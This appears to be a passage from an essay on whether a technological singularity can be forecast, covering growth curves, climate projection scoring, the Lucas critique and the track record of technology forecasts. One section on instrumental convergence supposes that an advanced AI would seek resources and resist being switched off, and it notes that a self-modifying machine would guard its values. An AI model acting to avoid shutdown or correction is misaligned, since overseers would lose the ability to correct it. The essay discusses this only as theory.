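A simplified game shows how both beliefs can be reasonable. Suppose that on each of 40 turns you can narrow the choice to three moves, of which one is sound and two lose. You can't tell which is which, so you give each a one-third probability. Deep Blue calculates far enough ahead to find the sound move every time. RandomBlue finds it one time in three, so its chance of getting through the game without a losing move is about 10⁻¹⁹. Your chance of guessing all of Deep Blue's moves is the same, because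 you would be guessing among the same three moves with the same odds.

You know that Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is good, but your list of probabilities leaves this out because you can't work out which move that is. Someone with unlimited computing power could, and the puzzle would disappear for her. Your list can still be good by ordinary standards. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each 5 per cent, you will be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about chess.

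A surprising move also means opposite things for the two programs. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, so your chances are probably worse than you thought. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably chosen a bad one at random, which improves your chances.

This way of reading surprises had a public test in March 2016, when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best human players. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that when professionals thought AlphaGo had made a mistake, the mistake was probably theirs. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added notes saying that the loss had partly invalidated his article, that the program was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that a few of its stupid-looking moves really were stupid.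 So we can take a strange move as a sign of strength only if the player has a record of not blundering in similar positions. A new kind of mind would lack the record that chess programs had by then.

An earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), gives an example outside games. Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict that they will arrive at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. To do so, he has to know that his friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the city.

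One reader replied that this is not strange, because a thermostat does the same. We can predict the temperature of a room without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and on how many people come in. This seems right, and it removes some of the mystery, since anything that corrects for disturbances will produce steady results by unpredictable steps. Another reader offered the example of a pinball, which bounces unpredictably but ends up in the hole at the bottom. That case differs because we could work out that the ball would reach the hole if we knew the probability of every bounce, but we could not work out that Kasparov would win from the probabilities of his individual moves.

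All these predictions depend on knowing the goal. Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, and the rules of chess define what counts as reaching it. If we knew only that a superhuman mind was good at getting what it wanted, we could predict that the world would come to match its goal, but not what that world would be like. We also could not identify the goal by assuming that whatever happened was what the mind wanted, because then no outcome could prove us wrong. Even a pebble that rolled into a ditch would count as having achieved its goal. We would have to infer the goal from some of the mind's actions and then test that inference on others.

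### Limits on what any mind can do

The laws of physics would still apply to a superhuman mind, and some of them lead to predictions that do not depend on what it wants. Nielsen gave several examples in the 1998 exchange. According to relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, so faster-than-light signals are very probably impossible. If so, a mind near a star ten light years away would have to wait at least twenty years for an answer from Earth, and a civilisation spread over many stars could not make quick decisions together, however intelligent its members were.

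Another of his examples shows that people can discover new limits without discovering new physics. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. They used only elementary facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s, but nobody had noticed this consequence before.

There are also mathematical limits. The Succinct Circuit Value problem is to find the output of a huge logic circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no method can solve every case efficiently on an ordinary computer, and Nielsen expected the same to be true of more exotic machines.

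These are the most secure predictions anyone can make about a transformed world, but they leave much open. The speed of light was already a limit in the age of steam trains, and knowing it would not have helped anyone foresee the jet airliner. A proof about the hardest cases of a problem rules out less than it seems to, because a clever machine may need to solve only the easy cases or find an approximate answer. Nielsen admitted that such limits might not be very interesting.

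Limits set the most that future technology can do. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a way to find out the least it will be able to do, which he called exploratory engineering. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, a design in this field leads to an understanding of what future manufacturing could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering. Drexler's own phrase, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, is "the timeless implications of known physical law".

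His model was the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out what rockets could do long before anyone could build a large one. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the speed a rocket gains:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after the fuel has gone)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A rocket needs to gain about 9 kilometres per second to reach orbit. If its exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, the logarithm has to be 3, so the rocket must weigh about 20 times as much at launch as it does when empty. Fuel would make up 95 per cent of the launch weight, leaving 5 per cent for the engines, tanks and cargo. That is difficult but not absurd, and it becomes easier if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way. According to the passage from Drexler in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), people in the early twentieth century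 understood the physics but did not yet have the engineering and metalworking skills.

This partly answers Popper. Later discoveries may provide a better way into space, but they do not stop the old way from working, so a sound lower bound remains valid as knowledge grows. Drexler did not think the method could answer everything. According to the summary of his lecture in Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), it can answer "a limited yet illuminating range of questions".

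The method is much weaker as a guide to what people will build. Drexler also proposed a law, recorded in Edge's *Drexler's Law*, that "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law". That is a claim about history, and calculations about rockets cannot establish it. The scholar Cyrus Mody treats nanotechnology's way of arguing about the future as an unusual form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along its own path and society has to follow. But people also have to want a technology enough to pay for it. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody went back for the next half-century, although it was still physically possible.

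### What minds with different goals have in common

We may know what a superhuman mind will need even if we do not know its goals. A system built to prove theorems and one built to plant forests could both do more with extra energy, money and computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Writers on AI risk use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

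We may be surer of an agent's methods than of its aims. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine. We might recognise its hard metal pipes as parts that have to keep their shape, and its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity. We could then conclude that somebody clever had designed the machine, even if we had no idea what it was for.

The argument shows that certain things would be useful to an agent, but not how hard the agent will try to get them. A system with a small task may stop when it finishes, and a system that cares about keeping promises may pass up resources it could take. The prediction is strongest for an agent with large, open-ended goals and few scruples, so it depends on what kind of agent people build.

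Humans may also be wrong about which intermediate goals are useful. Go players expected a strong opponent to build a visible lead in territory, since that seemed an obvious way to secure a win. AlphaGo's designers had made it maximise its chance of winning by any margin. Yudkowsky thought this was why it could look level with Lee while it was well ahead, though he was less sure after the fourth game. Anyone who judged AlphaGo's progress by territory would have misjudged the danger to Lee. Energy seems a safer guess, because almost any physical action needs it, but the example should make us cautious about longer lists of intermediate goals.

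Bostrom's track hypothesis is more ambitious. He argued roughly that the makers of the first superintelligence would influence its values, and that its technology would then let it arrange the world to suit those values. Influential people at the time would probably hold only a few different values, so the future would have a small number of "tracks", each leading to the best state of the world according to one of those values. We could predict that history would end up on one of these tracks without knowing how it would get there.

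Someone who knew which track the world was on might still know little about daily life there. For example, Bostrom accepted that even if people knew the dominant value was pleasure, they might be unable to say which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure or what it would be like to live in it.

The hypothesis also depends on the makers getting the values they intended. Bostrom thought it possible for a superintelligence to have the sole purpose of turning matter into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He acknowledged that a serious mistake could produce unintended values. If such mistakes are likely, we can't use the list of plausible human values to identify the possible tracks, and there could be a great many tracks. This is probably the most important weakness of the hypothesis, because it affects the prediction and not just our ability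 to picture the result.

### What competition selects

Answering Hanson's question about which kinds of mind would win out in competition requires reasoning like Darwin's. If minds differ, copies resemble their originals, and some kinds get copied more than others, those kinds will become common whether or not anyone wants them to. Biologists reason the same way when they expect resistant bacteria to spread in a hospital that uses a lot of antibiotics, even though they can't say which mutation will appear first.

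Economics can make such forecasts more definite. In 1998 Hanson noted that software minds would not face the biological limits on how fast workers can multiply. Suppose a software worker costs £1 an hour to run and earns £30. Its owner makes £29 an hour from each extra copy, so owners will keep making copies, and the growing supply will push their wage down towards £1. We don't have to understand the workers' thoughts to follow this argument.

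We have to assume that many owners compete and that nobody stops them from copying. If a government licensed each copy, or if one company owned all the software, the price could stay high. Selection also takes time, so if conditions change faster than a successful type can spread, the most common minds will be those that suited earlier conditions. And competition gives us little basis for predicting traits that don't affect success, which may include many that people most want to know about.

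Competition and the track hypothesis give different forecasts because they assume different distributions of power. A single agent in control could follow its values, but an agent with many rivals would fall behind if it used resources inefficiently. Bostrom thought economic rationality would make some behaviour predictable if several independent agents were competing, though he suspected that there might not be several. Someone who doesn't know how power will be distributed should therefore make two forecasts, each conditional on a different distribution.

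### A pattern that researchers have measured

Nobody can yet test these ideas against a world with superhuman minds, but in climate science, researchers have been able to score the pattern and the details separately. A projection of global temperature combines a model of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and other influences with a guess about how large those influences will be. According to RealClimate (2019), a website run by climate scientists, a model with perfect physics would still give the wrong temperature if the modellers assumed too much carbon dioxide. Some early modellers assumed 450 parts per million by 2020, well above the real figure.

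In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with what happened after publication, up to 2017 at the latest. They called a projection consistent with the observations if the 95 per cent range for the difference between them included zero. By that test, 10 of the 17 were consistent with the observed temperatures, while four projected too much warming and three too little.

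The researchers then corrected for wrong inputs. They measured influences on the climate as forcing, which is the change, in watts per square metre, in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. Eight of the projections assumed forcing that was clearly too strong or too weak, so the researchers divided each change in temperature by the corresponding change in forcing.

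Suppose climate modellers assumed 1.8 watts of extra forcing and projected 0.9 degrees of warming, but the actual figures were 1.2 watts and 0.6 degrees. The projected warming was 50 per cent too high. Each watt produced half a degree in both cases, though, so the model correctly predicted how much warming a given forcing would cause. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

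The economist McKitrick (2020), a critic of the study, divides a projection into the same two parts and agrees that the emissions forecasts come from outside the climate model. In *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, the United Nations' climate panel (IPCC) also used the comparison for some of the projections.

Neither score measures only how good the physics was. Several modellers in the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made their models respond too strongly. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. The two errors roughly cancelled, so some of the original ten were right partly by luck. The correction works badly when the assumed forcing is very different from the real one, as it was in one of the projections that failed. Estimates of the real forcing are also uncertain, which widens the range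 of results that count as consistent and makes the test easier to pass.

Even so, the result is good evidence that a conditional forecast can be right for decades even when its authors are wrong about the condition. The forecast was less useful to an engineer deciding in 1990 how high to build a sea wall, because predicting how much the sea would rise required a forecast of emissions as well as the physics.

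### Which regularities survive a change of rules

People change their behaviour when they expect conditions to change, whereas carbon dioxide traps heat in the same way whatever anyone expects. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas used this fact about people to criticise the forecasting models of his day. Economists were predicting the effects of new policies from how prices, spending and employment had moved together in the past. Lucas objected that those relationships depended on the old policies, so a new policy might change them.

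A baker might make the same mistake. He sells twice as much bread on the few days each year when he cuts the price, so he cuts it every day. Sales rise on the first day and then fall back, because his customers had been filling their freezers while the bread was cheap. His figures were accurate, but they described only how people respond to a rare discount.

The best-known case is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. For decades, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and some economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In the 1970s, several countries had high levels of both. The usual explanation is that workers and firms had come to expect inflation and allowed for it when they set wages and prices. In his lecture two years before Lucas's paper, Hayek attacked a similar mistake. He thought economists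 had trusted the correlation between total spending and employment because it was the one they could measure. In a postscript to later versions of the 1964 essay, he also warned that a "law" linking two parts of a complex system holds only while all the other parts keep the same values.

The Lucas critique is a serious problem for anyone who forecasts a singularity from past regularities, since a singularity is by definition a change that stops earlier methods from working. But the critique applies to some regularities more than others. Lucas wanted economists to build their models on things a new policy would not change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. A singularity might change both, so we would need something still more stable.

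The limits set by physics and mathematics pass this test easily. The usefulness of energy also passes, as long as there are agents with large goals. The track hypothesis passes only if a machine that can rewrite itself keeps its values. Bostrom was confident that it would keep the most fundamental ones, and there is good reason to expect this, because a machine that judged a change to its values by its present ones would usually count it as a loss. But that assumes the machine has settled values and can foresee what a change would do to them. The forecast about software workers' pay depends on property, contracts and open markets. Humans maintain these now, and nobody knows whether their successors would.

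Other regularities seem reliable only because the conditions behind them have never changed. For two centuries, most people who lost their jobs to machines eventually found other work, because there was always something people could do better or more cheaply than machines. If machines could do everything more cheaply, that history would be weak evidence that workers would recover again. We can see this because we know roughly why the pattern held. If nobody can explain a century-long trend, we can't tell whether its cause would persist.

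## Growth curves that point to a singularity

A few trends in human history have lasted thousands of years and would reach infinity this century if they continued. Nobody thinks anything will become infinite, but these curves are the most exact structural predictions anyone has offered about a singularity. The date predicted by the best-known curve passed in November 2026.

### Why some curves have a last day

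Money in a savings account grows exponentially. At 2 per cent a year it doubles about every 35 years, whether the balance is £10 or £10 million. The equation is dx/dt = a·x, where x is the balance and a is the growth rate. The balance can become enormous, but it is finite on every date.

Suppose instead that the growth rate rises as the quantity grows:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), with b greater than 0

This is hyperbolic growth. We can solve the equation by writing it as dx/x^(1+b) = a·dt and integrating from a starting value x₀ at time 0:

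x^(−b) = x₀^(−b) − a·b·t

The left side is 1 divided by a power of x, so it shrinks as x grows. The right side falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero at

t* = 1/(a·b·x₀^b)

As t approaches t*, x grows without limit. If x starts at 1, a is 0.02 and b is 1, this happens after 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 50 years. Exponential growth from the same start would have multiplied x by only 2.7 in that time. With a smaller positive b, x still grows without limit in a finite time, but it takes longer (500 years if b is 0.1).

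### The population doomsday of 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They collected 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years and fitted this curve to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. The fit corresponds to a b of about 1.01 in the general equation.

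Their explanation was that crowding harms most species, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. The economist Michael Kremer later built a more precise model, which Sandberg sets out. Kremer assumed that people multiply until each has just enough to live on, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. He also assumed that more people have more ideas, which makes technology improve faster. Together these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, so b is exactly 1, very close to the 1960 fit.

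The formula gives these figures, beside rounded estimates of the actual population:

| Year | Formula | Actual | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

For more than thirty years, the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. In an interview for Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the formula began to fail around 1993.

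The growth rate fell below what the formula required much earlier, by the mid-1970s. It had peaked at about 2 per cent in the 1960s and then declined, while the formula required it to keep rising. Because the population had started above the curve, the curve took almost another twenty years to overtake it. Anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the forecast was doing well long after the acceleration had stopped.

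The mechanism had broken down because extra output no longer led to extra people. As countries became richer and healthier, people chose to have smaller families. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the population at around 8.3 billion. According to an analysis reported in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), people are probably now having too few children to replace themselves.

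On the predicted day, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the choice of 13 November had been a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen pointed out that the fitted date had an error of plus or minus five and a half years. Even that range was too narrow, because a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17, according to *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve. The published range also depended on the assumption that growth would keep following a hyperbola, which it did not.

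Cohen added that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the criticism is unfair to the article, which ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat" to hold families at just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the work with von Foerster, whose tongue-in-cheek aim was to persuade people to act before scarce resources limited population for them.

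The article's subtitle also made a conditional claim, that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millennia". The claim wasn't wrong, but only because it assumed that population would stay on the curve, and the rest follows by arithmetic. The climate projections discussed earlier were more informative because researchers could test the physics separately from the condition.

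### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Population is a poor measure of growth once people use new wealth to live better instead of having more children. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, therefore studied world output, using 54 estimates that go back two million years. He suggested that history consists of a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. In the version he preferred, from a revision in 2000, the periods were:

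| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The economy was actually doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He attributed the difference to the world being in the middle of a slow transition from farming to industry, both broadly defined.

Hanson's curve had an average error of 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. We should expect his model to fit better because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three, so the smaller error is weaker support for his approach than it seems. The economic historian Brad De Long had also calculated the early output figures, among the 54 in the data, from population estimates by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income.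 Those early figures therefore aren't independent evidence for a pattern that people had already found in population.

Hanson found that each new mode had grown roughly 150 to 240 times faster than the one before. He calculated that another step of that size would produce an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Only two of his three sample values for this step came from transitions between human economies. The third came from comparing early human growth with the growth of animal brains.

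The result also depends heavily on the choice of model. When Hanson added four exponentials, the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message from June of that year, gave a range of one month to four years. The preferred model also did badly on timing. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. If the world was still moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, growth should have sped up after 2000, but output took about 19 years to double.

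Hanson made only a conditional forecast, and he allowed that growth might be near its fundamental limits. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he made the pattern easier to test by predicting that, within a century or so, the economy should change over about five years to a mode in which it doubles every month or faster. A century of ordinary growth would count heavily against this prediction, but that is a long time to wait for a result.

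### Roodman's model and the year 2047

A fitted curve usually comes with no account of why history departs from it. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to supply one. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, treats history as one of many paths that the world could have taken. In a simplified form, his model is:

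growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. B has the same role as b above, s is a constant, and δ covers steady influences such as equipment wearing out. The shocks accumulate, so if an epidemic delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, everything after it would happen later too.

Using estimates from 10,000 BC onwards, Roodman found that B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If we ignore δ and the shocks, each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by almost half. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports an even chance that the world economy will already be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

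In Roodman's model, the probability that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹. This figure assumes that the model is right and will stay right, and nobody could be nearly that sure of any economic model. Roodman notes that the projection conflicts with the laws of physics.

The model is also not well calibrated. Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, when only about a fifth should. History looks smoother than the model predicts, perhaps because estimates of ancient output leave out most of the real ups and downs. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman wrote that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may not provide more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate".

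Recent growth fits the model less well. According to the figures collected in *Hyperbolic growth*, the time world output took to double fell from 600 years in 1570 to 100 years in 1860 and 15 years in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer. Output per person in the United States has grown by a fairly steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820.

Roodman replies that steady growth is the stranger fact. In standard economic models, growth settles at a constant rate only because economists assume that something outside the model, such as technology or population, grows at a constant rate. If every input in a model depends on the economy, steady growth almost never occurs. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but two centuries of steady growth in a leading economy are still evidence, even if economists explain that growth badly.

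He takes the result to indicate a direction, not a date. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse if growth destroyed the natural resources it depends on. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. This prediction is much weaker than "infinity in 2047", but it is still a reason not to be certain that growth will stay near its present rate.

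### Thorstad's objection and the best reply

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes forecasts of machine intelligence and sets aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he thinks deserve separate study. But his central point applies to any curve of this kind. Fast growth now is not enough evidence of a singularity, because growth must continue through many further multiplications to produce one. The population curve is one of his examples of growth that did not continue.

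He also argues that growth could slow because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, companies got more than forty new drugs approved in the United States for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they got fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of components on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but chip research became eighteen times less productive, so companies had to keep spending more to maintain the pace.

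The best reply accepts all of this. Suppose that T is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant:

growth rate of T = c·R/T^β

The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If R stays fixed, growth slows down, as Thorstad expects. If R rises exponentially, technology can grow at a steady rate, which is roughly what happened with chips. But if better technology also increases the number of researchers, so that R is proportional to T^m, the equation becomes

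growth rate of T = c·T^(m−β)

Growth is hyperbolic whenever m is greater than β. Suppose that each doubling of technology makes further progress four times harder. If each doubling also lets the world support eight times as many researchers, the growth rate doubles. If it supports only twice as many, the growth rate halves.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes this argument in words. Models with diminishing returns are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880, because extra output stopped producing extra people. They also allow growth to accelerate if that link returns. People are unlikely to restore it by having more children, but machines that do research might, since a company can build more of them as soon as it has the money. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly notes that limits on human fertility might matter less if machine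 intelligence could replace human labour.

I. J. Good's argument needed a loop like this, and the equation shows that it produces an explosion only if m is greater than β. An explosion could therefore happen despite falling research productivity, or fail to happen even if researchers can be copied. Drug approvals and chips provide evidence only about β, and nobody has measured m for machine researchers over the range that matters. Adding researchers may also fail to speed up some work. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for an experiment that can't be hurried, unlimited help with the rest can make the project at most ten times faster. Thorstad is therefore right that supporters have not yet shown that the growth would last, but the reply gives a good reason not to treat it as wildly improbable.

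### Nordhaus's tests

In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. He thought the main issue was whether information technology could substitute for other things or whether people would always need them too.

Food became much cheaper in rich countries, but people didn't want ever more of it, so they spent a smaller part of their income on it. Even enormous progress in farming would now add little to the growth of those economies. If computing is like food, it will become a small part of spending as it gets cheaper. But if it can replace most other goods and most workers, its share will rise until its rapid progress determines how fast the whole economy grows.

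Nordhaus turned this into several tests. If a singularity were near, consumers would be spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest. The owners of capital, such as machines and software, would be receiving a growing share of national income, and productivity growth would be accelerating. He found that capital's share had risen, but productivity growth had not accelerated and consumers were not shifting their spending toward those goods. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

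These tests are more informative than another fitted curve, because each checks a step in a mechanism and economists can repeat them every few years. But they can detect only a gradual approach to a singularity. A sudden takeoff inside one laboratory might not appear in national statistics until it was well under way. Nordhaus's data also end before powerful AI systems spread in the 2020s, so his results are better evidence about the decades he studied than about the present.

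### What a curve can show by itself

A fitted growth curve can refute a claim even when no mechanism is known to explain it. The long record of output rules out the idea that economies have always grown at about today's rate, even allowing for large errors in the ancient figures. A forecaster who rules out another acceleration therefore needs an argument that would not also have ruled out the industrial revolution.

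A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date is also evidence that growth must stop following it before then. Sandberg quotes the researchers Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who say that such singularities do not occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". In 1960 anyone could have correctly concluded that population growth would have to leave the curve well before 2026. But the curve could not be used to predict whether famine, law or parents' choices would cause the change. A demographer who knew that birth rates had already fallen in the richest countries had some reason to expect that parents' choices would. That knowledge came from studying families rather than from fitting a better curve to population totals.

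## How accurate forecasts of technology have been over decades

There is only one world economy, so a theory about its growth gets few tests. Forecasts of particular inventions are far more common, and enough old ones have come due for researchers to check them. They usually find that slightly fewer than half were right. That share is hard to interpret because almost nobody recorded how surprising the predictions seemed at the time.

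### Inventions and their effects

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true. Counting the second group is generous, because a prediction without a deadline can be classed as "in process" indefinitely.

Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy, and specialists did no better in their own field than anyone else. Forecasters who expected things to stay the same were about as accurate as those who expected change. A sceptic therefore can't assume that predicting continuity is safer than predicting change.

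Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself. This makes sense because effects depend on many more people's choices. An engineer in 1900 might have worked out that cars would become cheap and reliable, but she would also have needed to know about wages, land prices, refrigerators and planning laws to foresee out-of-town supermarkets.

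However, predictions about both inventions and their effects can be structural or specific. H. G. Wells made both kinds in his 1901 book *Anticipations*. According to The Wilson Quarterly, he expected cities to grow enormously, which they did, and the New York area to reach 40 million people, about twice its population a century later. His structural prediction did better, but this is one example from one author. The magazine also reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired government analyst, judged about 80 per cent of the book's predictions at least partly right. Wise's forecasters did much worse, but people may still read *Anticipations* partly because so much of it came true.

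### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel how many had arrived.

According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight judges gave each item a mark from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 3 for something that had not happened yet but might. An item counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent of items passed. If four judges gave an item 1 and four gave it 3, it would pass even though half the panel thought it hadn't happened yet.

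Accuracy varied widely by field. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, so the other fields combined must have scored below 45 per cent. The four best-rated items included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The four lowest-rated included two on human hibernation, one for days and one for months, and one on using nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

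Progress already under way in 1967 is a more likely explanation for the difference than loose wording. The cost of computing was already falling quickly and steadily, while nobody had made comparable progress towards hibernation. One of the best-rated items, cheap, high-capacity communication "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", described a service and left the means open. But the forecasts of hibernation also left the means open, and the successful forecast of satellite broadcasts named a particular technology. Albright grouped the items by field and not by kind of claim, so his results don't show whether structural predictions did better.

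Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading of this remark, but points out that they separately listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would bet at even money "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one mean a probability of 83 per cent, so they presumably considered each item on the main list more likely than that.

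### Three science-fiction writers

In 2022 the research firm Arb scored predictions from the nonfiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, chose them because he wanted to study people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for predicting it correctly.

Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' published nonfiction. It marked each prediction about technology as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky then counted only those that looked at least thirty years ahead.

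He gives separate totals for predictions about what technology would be able to do. Subtracting these from the overall totals leaves the predictions about how technology would interact with the economy and culture:

| Writer | Technology: right | Technology: wrong | Effects: right | Effects: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 | 4 | 12 | 25 |
| Clarke | 85 | 82 | 44 | 66 |
| Heinlein | 14 | 20 | 5 | 21 |
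| All three | 110 (51%) | 106 | 61 (35%) | 112 |

All three writers were worse at predicting effects, as Wise's forecasters had been. Clarke made about 70 per cent of these predictions, so the totals mostly reflect his judgement. Still, the agreement with Wise's results makes the pattern more believable.

Karnofsky thought the record looked fine. The three forecasters wrote casually, giving no probabilities and little argument, but still got many surprising things right. In 1964 Asimov said that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky accepted that past forecasters were often overconfident, but argued that overconfident people can still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. A reader who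 knows that a forecaster is right 45 per cent of the time can ignore his confident tone and still learn from him.

The same data support a harsher reading. Karnofsky's percentages leave out 69 ambiguous cases and near misses. If these count as wrong, the share of correct predictions falls from 44 to 37 per cent. Almost none of the predictions named a year and a measurable threshold, and Arb marked some as right even though they said only that something might well happen. Of Heinlein's predictions that the scorers considered difficult, only one was right and sixteen were wrong.

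Karnofsky also lists 25 predictions that were difficult, purely about technology and tied to a date. Eleven were right, seven were wrong and seven were unclear. These are the closest thing in the data to a sample of specific predictions, and they did no worse than the rest. But 25 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Arb did not compile a matching set of structural predictions.

The critics are right to object to the percentages, since a vague prediction that comes true should earn less credit than a precise one. But this doesn't show that the three writers knew nothing. Whether 37 per cent is a good score depends on what a well-informed person would have expected at the time.

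### Why a hit rate means so little

In 2019 Muehlhauser published a wider review for Open Philanthropy of how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. His main finding was that old forecasting exercises provide very little evidence about this.

Imprecise wording is one reason some forecasts are hard to check. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not define how accurate "reliable" was. Anyone can check a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual number was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was 4 per cent too high.

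Structural predictions can be precise, but many old forecasts named a clear subject without a clear threshold for judging whether they came true, such as the 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Researchers could only score the forecasts that people happened to write, so none of these studies fairly compares structural predictions with specific ones.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers commissioned by Open Philanthropy found two sources of population figures, but neither covered 2000 exactly, and the count also depends on how city boundaries are drawn.

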